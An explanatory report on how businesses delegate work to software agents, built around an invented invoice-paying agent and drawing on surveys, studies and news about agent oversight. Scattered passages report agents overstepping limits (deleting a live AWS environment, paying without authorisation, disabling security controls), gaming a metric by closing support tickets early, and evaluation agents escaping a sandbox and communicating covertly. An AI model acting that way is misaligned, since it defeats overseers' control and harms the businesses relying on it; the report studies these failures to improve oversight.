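# How people and software agents coordinate in business systems when neither has full information

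## Software agents at work: the basic ideas

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal someone has given it. The tools connect it to other systems, such as a mailbox, an accounts ledger, a code repository or a bank's payment service. Companies use agents to pay invoices, change code, answer customers and move meetings. An agent's supervisor is the person it does this work for or the person who oversees it. Delegation means giving the agent a task and the authority to carry it out. Neither side has full information. The agent often lacks a clear statement of what the supervisor wants, and the supervisor often cannot tell what the agent has done.

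Before the current technology, textbooks had long defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts rationally in it, which is broad enough to include a chess program. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on mixed teams of people and AI, lists what distinguishes agents built on large language models (the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals). These agents plan and execute several steps in sequence, explain their output, sustain long exchanges with a user, revise their own work, and take actions as well as recommend them.

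A fixed automated workflow also takes actions, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. For example, it might schedule the payment if the invoice total equals the order total, and otherwise put the invoice in a queue for a clerk. The same input always produces the same result, and a case the programmer did not foresee fails the same way every time. An agent picks each step after processing the result of the last one, so it may search old emails for a missing order number or write to the supplier, though nobody listed those steps. A chatbot that only answers can explain how to treat a mismatched invoice and draft the email, but a wrong answer does no damage until a person acts on it. An agent can act on a wrong answer before anyone reviews it, unless somebody builds in a review step.

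Agents are now fairly common in large companies. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, an annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, report that 40 percent of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, meaning it had moved past experiments. The share was 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organizations it stayed at 22 percent. These are percentages of respondents, not companies, and they don't measure how much of a company's work agents do. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* suggests that use is still uneven across business functions. Of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 12 percent reported scaling agents in IT, the leading function, and 3 percent in manufacturing.

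### One invoice, from instruction to payment

In this invented example, a mid-sized manufacturer uses a software agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent reads invoices as they arrive by email, checks each one against a purchase order (the company's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price) and pays those that match. It can also edit supplier records, including the bank accounts the company pays into. About 200 invoices arrive each week. The supervisor runs the accounts payable team and used to do the matching by hand.

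The supervisor tells the agent to pay invoices that match their orders and to settle small differences without asking. The agent has not been given a figure for "small", and the supervisor cannot see what figure it will use.

A packaging supplier sends an invoice for £5,150, which covers 400 cartons at £12.50 each plus £150 for delivery. The agent finds an order for 400 cartons at the same price, but the order totals £5,000 and has no line for delivery, so the invoice is 3 percent over. The purchasing manager agreed in a phone call last spring to pay for delivery, but no system the agent can search has a record of that call.

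Next the agent checks the warehouse system, which shows 380 cartons received. Either the supplier sent 20 too few, worth £250, or the last 20 are in the yard and haven't been scanned. The agent can't tell which, because it has no information about the yard. The supervisor could find out in a minute by ringing the warehouse, but no one has told them about the discrepancy.

The bank account number on the invoice differs from the one in the supplier record. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have altered the invoice to divert the payment. The agent's permissions, meaning what the connected systems technically allow it to do, let it overwrite the old number. The supervisor never meant to delegate that decision and may not know that the agent can make it, because the IT department granted edit access so that the agent could correct postal addresses.

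Suppose the agent finds an email that appears to come from the supplier's usual contact and announces the new account. It updates the record and submits the payment of £5,150. The bank's system doesn't respond within the time limit, so the agent submits the payment again and receives a confirmation. If the first request also went through, £10,300 has left the company, and if the email was a forgery, none of it has reached the supplier. That evening, the supervisor's screen shows only that an invoice for £5,150 was paid.

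### Three kinds of uncertainty

The gaps in the invented case need different remedies. Some of the uncertainty is about what the supervisor wants, such as how large a difference counts as small and whether permission to settle differences covers charges for things nobody ordered. Only the supervisor, or someone with the same authority, can answer these questions. Even the supervisor may not have an answer ready, since few managers have a number for "small" in mind until they have to pick one. Lou and colleagues attribute the difficulty of aligning agents with human objectives partly to people's trouble in stating their goals.

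The missing cartons and the new bank account create uncertainty about the state of the business systems and whether their records match reality. Asking the supervisor helps less here, because the supervisor may know no more than the agent. Evidence from another source is more useful, such as a call to the supplier on a phone number the company had before the suspicious invoice arrived.

The unanswered payment request is an example of uncertainty about whether an action will work. Before submitting the payment, the agent can only predict whether the bank will accept the request, reject it or fail to respond. If no confirmation comes afterwards, the agent is uncertain about the current state of the systems, because it doesn't know whether the money has gone. If it assumes that the payment failed and submits it again, it will sometimes pay twice.

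An agent that confuses uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about what the company wants can ask the wrong person. Suppose it doesn't know how many cartons arrived and asks the supervisor whether to pay. The supervisor knows what the company wants but not what was delivered. Assuming that the agent has checked the delivery, the supervisor approves the payment, even though nobody has counted the cartons.

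### Situation awareness and common ground

Researchers who study pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators use the term situation awareness for a person's grasp of what is going on. In the standard account, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed from the late 1980s, it has three levels. Perception is taking in the relevant elements of a situation. Comprehension is understanding what those elements mean for the person's goals. Projection is foreseeing what will happen next.

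The supervisor of the invented invoice agent could reach the first level, perception, without reaching the other two. From the activity log, the supervisor perceives that the agent changed a supplier's account number at 10:42 and paid that supplier at 10:44. Comprehension would mean recognizing that this sequence looks like invoice fraud. Projection would mean realizing that next month's payments will go to the same account. A log that lists every event supports perception but may do very little to support comprehension or projection.

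Critics have objected that it is circular to blame an operator's mistake on lost awareness when the mistake is itself the evidence that awareness was lost. This objection is strong when investigators infer awareness from the outcome, but weaker when they measure awareness separately and check whether the results predict performance. For example, they might pause the work and ask the supervisor which account the next payment will go to.

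Team members need shared situation awareness as well as individual knowledge. Shared situation awareness is agreement between them on the parts of the situation that both need for their work. In the invented example, the agent and the supervisor both need to know which invoices are in dispute and which bank account is valid. The agent can do without the supervisor's knowledge of next quarter's budget, and the supervisor can do without the layout of each invoice file. Lou and colleagues extend Endsley's scheme to teams of people and AI by giving the AI its own perception, comprehension and projection alongside the person's. They offer this as a research framework and have not tested it, and other researchers dispute whether awareness has to be shared at all.

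Common ground is a broader idea, which Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) define in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* as the pertinent knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. They argue that it lets each party understand the other's messages. Two clerks who have worked together for years both take "small" to mean under £50 without having to say so. The invented agent lacks the shared history that gives the word this meaning.

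Putting information where everyone can see it does not create common ground, because people still don't know who else has noticed it. Klein, Woods and colleagues describe an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on the large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called that person to make sure. Similarly, nobody can tell from an entry in the invoice agent's log whether the supervisor has read it.

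Klein, Woods and colleagues argue that common ground rests on a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to work toward shared goals, repair misunderstandings when they come to light, and give a signal before dropping out. In 2004 they judged that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into such an agreement, and they pictured future agents as teammates in the way a young child or a novice can be one. Part of that judgement is now out of date, because agents built on language models can restate an instruction, ask what a word means, and report in plain language that they cannot finish. Measurement is needed to establish whether they do these things at the right moments.

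### Observability, predictability and directability

Research on human-agent teams has settled on three requirements an agent must meet for people to work with it. An agent is observable if its teammates can see its status, its intentions and what it is about to do. It is predictable if they can foresee its behavior well enough to plan their own. It is directable if they can change what it does when conditions or priorities shift. Klein, Woods and colleagues discuss all three, with observability under the heading of revealing status and intentions.

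Their case for observability comes from aviation. Advanced flight-deck automation often left airline pilots wondering what it was doing, why, and what it would do next. In one type of incident, ice builds up on a wing and the autopilot compensates for the uneven lift without alerting the crew. The pilots discover the problem only when the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, so they take over late and unprepared. An invoice agent could produce the same pattern more slowly. If a supplier's charges rise by 1 percent a month and the agent keeps paying because it treats the difference as small, the supervisor sees only paid invoices until the gap exceeds the agent's limit. The usual remedy is an alarm at a set threshold, but Klein, Woods and colleagues warn that such alarms tend to go off too early or too late because their thresholds are rigid.

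Agents are useful because they can adapt, but Klein, Woods and colleagues point out that making an agent more adaptable may also make it harder to predict. People readily hand tasks to simple, transparent mechanisms that behave the same way every time. A fixed workflow that rejects every invoice with an unlisted delivery charge is annoying, but its supervisor knows exactly what it will do. The agent in the invented example may accept the charge this week and query it next week because of an email it found in between. People learn to predict each other by working together for a long time, and bureaucracies with high staff turnover use written procedures to replace that missing experience. A newly installed agent is probably closer to the second case.

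People must also be predictable to agents. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argue in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* that joint activity depends on each participant being able to predict the attitudes and actions of the others. A supervisor who approves delivery charges in March and complains about them in April makes the agent's task harder, however good the agent is.

Directability includes more than giving new instructions. Klein, Woods and colleagues emphasize policies, which they define as rules that regulate a system's behavior without changing its code or requiring its cooperation. If the supervisor tells the hypothetical agent to pay nothing above £1,000, the limit depends on the agent interpreting and following the instruction correctly. The company can enforce the limit regardless of what the agent does by setting it in the payment system.

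Signals, checks and explanations take time for both people and agents, and Klein, Woods and colleagues make controlling that time a separate requirement. A supervisor who reads a full explanation of each of the 200 weekly invoices can observe the agent's work, but may save no time compared with doing the matching without it.

### The hardest work and the least practice

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper that draws mainly on industrial process plants, that a supervisor may need to know more as an agent becomes able to do more. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the human operator. The operator must then monitor the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes people less able to do either.

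Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may have lost it. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they gain such knowledge by acting and seeing the results. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and they need more skill than average. They also need a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

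Monitoring is also difficult for people. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log does not solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A person also has no good basis for checking a computer's decisions one by one if the company installed it because it makes those decisions better than people do. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

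Suppose the invoice agent settles 190 of the 200 weekly invoices and passes the other 10, which have odd charges, partial deliveries or changed bank accounts, to the supervisor. The supervisor can handle them because of years spent matching ordinary invoices by hand. A successor who has seen only the exceptions will not have that experience. Bainbridge recorded the same worry about plants whose first monitors were former manual operators.

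Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to office work. Process plants can run out of control in seconds, while most invoices can wait until the next day, and Bainbridge accepted that a system can shut itself down where doing so is simple and inexpensive. The half-hour limit also can't be assumed to apply to a supervisor who can review a list of payments at their own pace. The points about fading knowledge and about checking decisions one no longer makes seem to apply to office work with little change. Researchers now use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the loss of awareness and skill in people who only monitor automation, and have run experiments on how well such people take over.

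How exposed a supervisor is to this problem depends partly on the form of oversight. In one arrangement, often called having a human in the loop, the agent sends an approval prompt, a request that a person allow one specific action, and waits. In the other, with a human on the loop, the agent goes ahead while a person watches and can step in. If the person is away, a payment is delayed under the first arrangement but goes through under the second. Approval takes more of the supervisor's time. At two minutes each, the invented agent's 200 invoices would take 6 hours and 40 minutes a week. Approval also keeps the supervisor in contact with ordinary cases, provided that the supervisor reads them. Watching takes less time, but Bainbridge's objections apply to it directly.

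Financial firms in Britain still mostly keep people in charge of taking action. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarizes a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80 percent had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, and only 2 percent reported agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10 percent of respondents used or planned to use agents for actions such as executing trades or initiating payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The hypothetical invoice agent, which pays suppliers by itself, would be unusual among them. That may soon change, since the FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

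## Setting the task, the limits of authority and the person responsible

A company that lets an agent make payments has more to decide than one that only lets it recommend them. Someone has to specify what the agent should achieve, what it must avoid, which actions it may take, how much it may spend and when it must stop. The company also needs a named person who is responsible for the result.

### What a delegation has to settle

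People usually delegate a task to an agent in a sentence or two of plain language, and the agent decides whatever they left unspecified. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what users object to in those decisions. They used a language model to search 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities for accounts of agents that carried out a task in a way the user had not expected, excluding cases where the agent lacked the ability to do it. They found 6,623 incidents in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories.

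Several of the larger incident categories involve something people often leave unspecified when they delegate a task. In 15.4 percent of the incidents the agent kept running after it had stopped making progress, and in 9.1 percent it used far more time or money than the user thought the task was worth. One user described an agent that apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Agents worked outside the task in 7.5 percent of incidents and took consequential actions without asking in 4.2 percent. Clearer terms would not have prevented every incident, though, because in another 13 percent the agent ignored an explicit instruction.

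These are shares of what people chose to post about. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users written scenarios of the failures and asked whether the same thing had happened to them. The resulting ranking did not correlate with the one from Reddit, though continuing to run without making progress was among the most common failures in both.

Complaints about ignored instructions and plans fell from 31 percent of the Reddit incidents to 21 percent between January 2025 and June 2026, while complaints about stopping and cost grew as a share. Mittal and colleagues suggest that as models got better at following instructions, users gave them larger tasks with more room for waste. If so, spending limits and stopping conditions matter more as agents improve.

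The supervisor of the invented invoice agent told it only to pay invoices that match their orders and to settle small differences. A fuller version of that invented delegation could look like this:

| What to settle | Terms for the invented invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Goal | Pay each supplier what the company owes, once, by the due date |
| Constraints | Pay only for goods that the warehouse has recorded as received |
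| Allowed actions | Read invoices, orders and supplier emails; correct postal addresses; submit payments; make no changes to bank accounts |
| Spending limits | At most £100 or 2 percent above the order, whichever is lower; at most £10,000 per invoice and £400,000 per week |
| Stopping conditions | Stop work on an invoice if the bank does not confirm a payment, or after three failed searches for the order |
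| Person responsible | The head of accounts payable, by name |

The goal needs its own line because following a rule that usually serves the goal can sometimes fail to serve it. An agent told only to pay invoices that match will pay a duplicate, since the duplicate matches too. One Reddit user in the collection had judged a support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that anything worked.

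More detail is not always better, because a delegation that spelled out every step would turn the agent back into a fixed workflow. *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026), a commentary by two advisers on teamwork, compares an agent that takes on a whole body of work to an outside service provider. The client sets the outcome, the standards, the constraints and the cases that must come back for a decision, and the provider chooses the method.

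### Three limits on the same invoice

Writing the terms down does not put them into effect. Suppose, in the invented example, that the £100 limit appears in the company's accounts manual but the supervisor never mentions it to the agent. The supervisor's instruction allows "small" differences, which the agent takes to mean up to 5 percent. The payment system accepts any payment from the agent up to £10,000.

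The packaging supplier's invoice for £5,150 is £150, or 3 percent, over its order. The manual, which is the company's official position, forbids the payment. But the agent interprets its instruction as allowing the payment and the payment system accepts it, so it goes through despite the manual.

Giving the agent the manual would usually help, but the agent would still have to find the right rule and decide whether an unordered delivery charge counts as a price difference. The agent has to interpret both instructions and written policies, so one misreading can defeat both. A limit in the payment system applies however the agent interprets the rules. If the company configures that system to reject any payment more than £100 above the linked order, the £5,150 payment fails even when the agent is sure it is fine.

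A limit on the agent's authority has to match the harm it is meant to prevent. The cap of £10,000 per payment would not stop the agent from paying the same £5,150 invoice twice, because each payment is under the cap, but a rule that accepts only one payment per invoice number would prevent it. Without a weekly cap in the payment system, the agent could pay 200 invoices of £10,000 each, a total of £2 million, in a week, even if its instructions sound modest.

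Permissions also can't account for facts the system doesn't record. The payment system can compare amounts, but it has no record of the phone call in which the purchasing manager agreed to pay for delivery. Handling ordinary cases correctly still depends mostly on instructions, and permissions limit the damage when an instruction fails. But tight permissions can create extra work. If the IT department withdrew the agent's edit access to supplier records, someone would have to correct postal addresses by hand again. Letting the agent edit the address field but not the bank account field avoids most of that work. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* uses a similar invoice case and suggests that a change of bank details go through a separate verification process outside the agent's control.

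None of this works if the agent can change its own permissions or find a way around them. In 1.3 percent of the Reddit incidents that Mittal and colleagues collected, the agent bypassed or disabled a security control to continue its task. Of the 17 users they asked about this failure, 5 had experienced it. Some companies also automatically check each action against the agent's authority as it comes up.

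### An outage at Amazon

Excess permissions led to an outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, though the company and the press disagree about how much an agent contributed. The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment," and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer operating it and gave it the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires.

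Amazon rejects this account. It attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls," and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told reporters that AI tools were involved by coincidence, that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that that outage affected AWS "entirely false."

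TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that the agent deleted the environment. In both accounts, though, someone's access was wider than intended. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but an engineer can hold excess access for years without ever thinking of deleting a live system. An agent working under that engineer's account may treat deletion as one more way to finish the job. Amazon has not published its internal review of the outage, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened here.

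In response, AWS required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use, and gave staff more training.

Fortune (2026) reported in March that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a single week, and that an internal document had initially named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents. Someone removed that reference before the meeting at which staff were to discuss it. Six days later, Fortune (2026) carried Amazon's public answer that only one incident involved AI and that AI had not caused it. Amazon also said its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have, so by that account the limits were again too loose.

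### When the agent oversteps and succeeds

A user can also accept that an agent did a task competently but regret that it acted without explicit authorization. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this delegation regret. They asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The tasks were to find a payment deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare internship offers, plan a two-day schedule, and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

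The students most wanted the agent to ask before acting on the email task, where their ratings for this averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other four tasks. Their trust was also lowest for the email, averaging 3.10, compared with 3.80 or more for the other tasks. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the message without asking for confirmation. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a review.

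That answer is awkward for anyone who writes instructions, because this student had explicitly authorized the action. People apparently do not always notice what they are authorizing until they see it done. Listing "draft" and "send" as separate actions in the delegation would at least make them decide whether to authorize each one.

Pochampally and colleagues think that the students withdrew trust because the email was irreversible and another person would see it, and that high stakes alone did not have this effect. Their evidence is the assignment check, which they designed as the highest-stakes task but for which students wanted approval least. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the agent only identified a file in that task, and the student decided whether to submit it. The authors acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways and that their design can't separate the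 effects of those differences. The email also scored lowest for success, at 3.70 against 4.30 or higher for the other tasks, so some of the distrust may have been about the writing.

It also bothered people when the agent did smaller things without being asked. While planning the schedule, it saved a file nobody had requested, and 8 of the 20 students said this surprised them.

Suppose the agent in the invented example pays the £150 delivery charge, and the purchasing manager later confirms having agreed to it. The payment was correct, but the agent had no evidence of the agreement when it paid. A supervisor who looks only at the outcome will record a success and leave the agent's limits unchanged, so the agent may later pay a similar charge that nobody agreed to.

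### Which tasks to hand over

Agents' reliability varies widely between tasks, even inside one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents doing research work at the company completed, without help, 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a new model), 35 percent of those that involved launching the runs, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, with 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

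Success rates are also changing quickly, doubling from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI cautioned that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The same caution applies to any company that keeps such figures, because the success rate on delegated tasks is a poor predictor of success on the tasks people have kept for themselves.

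A supervisor also cannot use how hard people find a task to predict how well an agent will do it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "jagged" for models that match experts on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. The practical answer is to measure the agent's performance, for example by letting it propose payments for a few weeks and comparing its proposals with what the clerks actually did.

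The success rate an agent needs for delegation to save time depends on how long its work takes to check. Let *d* be the time a person needs to do the task, *c* the time needed to check the agent's work, and *s* the agent's success rate. If the check catches every failure and the person then redoes the task by hand, delegation takes *c* + (1 − *s*)*d* on average. Delegation therefore saves time only when *s* is greater than *c*/*d*.

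Suppose that matching an invoice takes six minutes by hand and checking the agent's work takes two. If the team redoes failed matches by hand, the agent saves time only when it succeeds more than a third of the time. If it succeeds 79 percent of the time, a figure borrowed from OpenAI only for illustration, each invoice takes an average of 2 + 0.21 × 6, or about 3.3 minutes, and the team saves nearly half its time. At 25 percent, the average is 2 + 0.75 × 6, or 6.5 minutes, which is longer than matching by hand.

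The formula leaves out failures that the check misses. At the higher success rate, the hypothetical team saves about nine hours a week on 200 invoices, worth roughly £228 at £25 an hour. One undetected payment of £5,150 to a fraudster would cancel more than 22 weeks of savings. This is a good reason to delegate the matching but not changes to bank accounts.

Staff may object to giving a task to an agent even when the agent can do it at an acceptable cost. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks, and had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks. Workers favored automation for 46.1 percent of the tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. Both groups placed each task on a five-level scale, from work the agent does alone to work it cannot do without continuous human involvement. Workers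 wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5 percent of tasks, and the two groups chose the same level for only 26.9 percent.

Some of this is people protecting their jobs, but more workers were worried about accuracy. Among the 28 percent who voiced concerns in interviews, 45 percent mentioned accuracy and reliability, and 23 percent mentioned losing their jobs. A company can address doubts about accuracy with its own measurements. Shao and colleagues collected their data in the first five months of 2025, so the experts' view of what agents can do is well out of date. Unless workers' wishes have changed just as fast, the gap has probably widened.

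### Who decides, and what expertise adds

Once a task is under way, people and agents tend to split the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

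This division makes sense when execution is easy to undo, as it usually is with unreleased code. It works less well for payments. In the invented case, the choice of whether to resubmit a payment after the bank fails to respond looks like a detail of execution, but it can cost the company £5,150.

Anthropic also had the model rate each person's expertise at the task. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, meaning success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time. The rate was 28 to 33 percent for people rated intermediate or higher, with most of the gain coming between novice and intermediate. The agent took about 12 actions per prompt from an expert, compared with 5 for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

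The relevant expertise is knowledge of the work, which need not include programming. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can tell the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs.

These results are somewhat circular. The model judged expertise partly by whether the person or the agent corrected the other, so someone may look like a novice because the session went badly. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type, value and subject, but this does not remove the problem, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards. Even allowing for these limits, the results suggest that someone who knows accounts payable should write the invoice agent's terms, with the IT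 department's help on permissions. Bainbridge's old worry applies here too, because people gain that knowledge by doing the work that the agent is about to take over.

### Managing agents like employees

Companies have long delegated work to people whose aims differ from their own. The journalist Timothy Lee argued in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, August 2025) that most of the methods they use will work on agents. He was replying partly to a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, which warned that competition might force companies to cut back on expensive human checks. Lee had some sympathy with the premise. The coding agent he tested kept asking permission to run commands he often didn't understand, and he soon began approving whole classes of them in advance.

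Lee proposes limiting access so that most of those questions become unnecessary. A new employee gets a key to one office and a login for the files the job requires, which security specialists call the principle of least privilege. Lee thinks it works better on agents than on people. An employee does many jobs in a week and needs broad access, while a company can start a fresh copy of an agent for each task. It can put that copy in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that holds only what the task needs, and delete the copy if the result is poor. Good results go through the checks that software teams already use on each other's code: automated tests, review by an experienced developer, and release to a small share of users first.

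The Amazon case supports Lee's choice of remedy, since AWS responded with ordinary peer review, but it gives less reason to expect that companies will apply the remedy in time. Lee conceded that some organizations would fail to supervise their agents, but AWS has about as much experience with access controls as any company. Lee also expected programmers to spend the time they save on reviewing code. In a survey of 1,100 developers that TechTarget cites, 96 percent did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48 percent always checked it before committing it. The survey came from SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool, but the gap is large.

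Sandboxes have proved less secure than Lee assumed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI reports that its work on safety and alignment grew markedly after its response to the incident. Paying invoices is very different from a hacking test, but an argument that relies on isolation is sound only if the agents are in fact isolated.

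Much business work also lacks a stage where it can wait for review. Code can sit in a sandbox until someone has reviewed it, but a payment takes effect when the bank executes it. A company can create a waiting stage by holding the agent's payments in a queue until the end of the day, but it has to build that queue, whereas software teams already had sandboxes.

The comparison with employees also fails on motives. An employee whose login gives too much access usually knows not to use it, and might be fired for doing so. A company cannot count on either restraint with an agent. Describing agents as staff may even make people check their work less well. Ferrazzi and Smith cite research by Emma Wiles of Boston University in which people caught 18 percent fewer errors when they believed the work came from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot. Lee's case is strong for controls that work whatever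 the worker is like, such as narrow access and review before release, but weak for the large part of ordinary management that relies on conscience, reputation and fear of dismissal.

### The person who answers for the result

Since a company cannot hold a software agent responsible, it has to decide in advance which person will be. The managers whom ITPro interviewed mostly want a named owner for every important workflow. Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make says, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." The owner must have the power to change or suspend the workflow, since otherwise naming an owner only identifies whom to blame.

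Donna Wilczek of Basware, which sells invoice software, distinguishes the executive who approves an agent's role from the employee who reviews a single exception. The executive is responsible for the design, and the employee only for a decision that he or she was really able to make. These are opinions from people who sell such systems, but the distinction is useful in the hypothetical fraud case. If responsibility falls on whoever was closest to the mistake, the supervisor is blamed for a permission that the IT department granted.

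Naming the head of accounts payable as owner would fix this only if that person gets a list of the agent's actual permissions and can have them changed. An owner who has to file a request with IT and wait until Monday has little control over an agent that pays suppliers on Friday night. ITPro advises companies to test how quickly they can withdraw an agent's authority.

### What the law requires of overseers

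The European Union's AI Act turns parts of this into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI for recruitment and for judging people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit each system's risks, autonomy and setting. The design must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the human tendency to rely on it too much. It must also let them disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system safely.

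Article 26 covers deployers, the organizations that use a system in their work. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them. The requirement for authority matters most when naming the person responsible, because a deployer cannot meet the duty by appointing someone without the power to intervene.

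These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The authority asks organizations to choose suitable uses and to restrict an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deploying it. They should then define the checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, test and control the agent throughout its life, and give users the information and training to use it responsibly.

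Much of Article 14 of the AI Act suits systems that produce a score or a recommendation, which a person can interpret and then ignore. Once an agent has sent money, ignoring its output doesn't help, and reversing the payment depends on the bank. The Singapore framework instead starts with what the agent can access, which was the problem with the hypothetical invoice agent, but no regulator can fine a company for neglecting the framework. A manufacturer that followed it would have to decide, before deploying an agent, what access it should have to bank accounts. The AI Act would probably not impose that duty on the same manufacturer, because paying suppliers is not on its list of high-risk uses.

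## How an agent decides whether to act, ask or wait

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do the wrong thing. Before each action, it can go ahead, ask a person, or wait for more information. Every question takes someone's attention and delays the work, so an agent that asks about everything saves its supervisor little time. But if it never asks, it will eventually make a mistake such as paying a forged invoice. How often an agent should ask depends on a few quantities that a company can estimate at least roughly.

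### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's intended action is wrong, and *L* the loss if it is. Acting without asking then costs *pL* on average. Asking costs *c*, which covers the reviewer's attention and the delay. If the reviewer catches an error with probability *q*, some errors still get through, and the average cost of asking comes to *c* + (1 − *q*)*pL*. Asking is cheaper than acting when

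*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the loss that the question prevents on average.

Suppose the invented manufacturer has an American branch that uses the same invoice agent. The agent is about to pay $4,000, and there is a 3 percent chance that the payment is wrong and the company loses all of it. Asking the supervisor costs $16, including $6 for the supervisor's attention and $10 for the delay.

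| Average cost in the invented case | Pay without asking | Ask, *q* = 0.5 | Ask, *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from errors | $120 | $60 | $108 |
| Cost of the question | $0 | $16 | $16 |
| Total | $120 | $76 | $124 |

Asking a supervisor who catches half of the errors saves $60 on average and costs $16, so the agent should ask. With the same agent and invoice, a supervisor who catches one in ten saves only $12, and the company would do better to let the agent pay the invoice without asking. The break-even catch rate is 16/120, or about 13 percent, and a company that has never measured its reviewers can't know whether they are above or below it.

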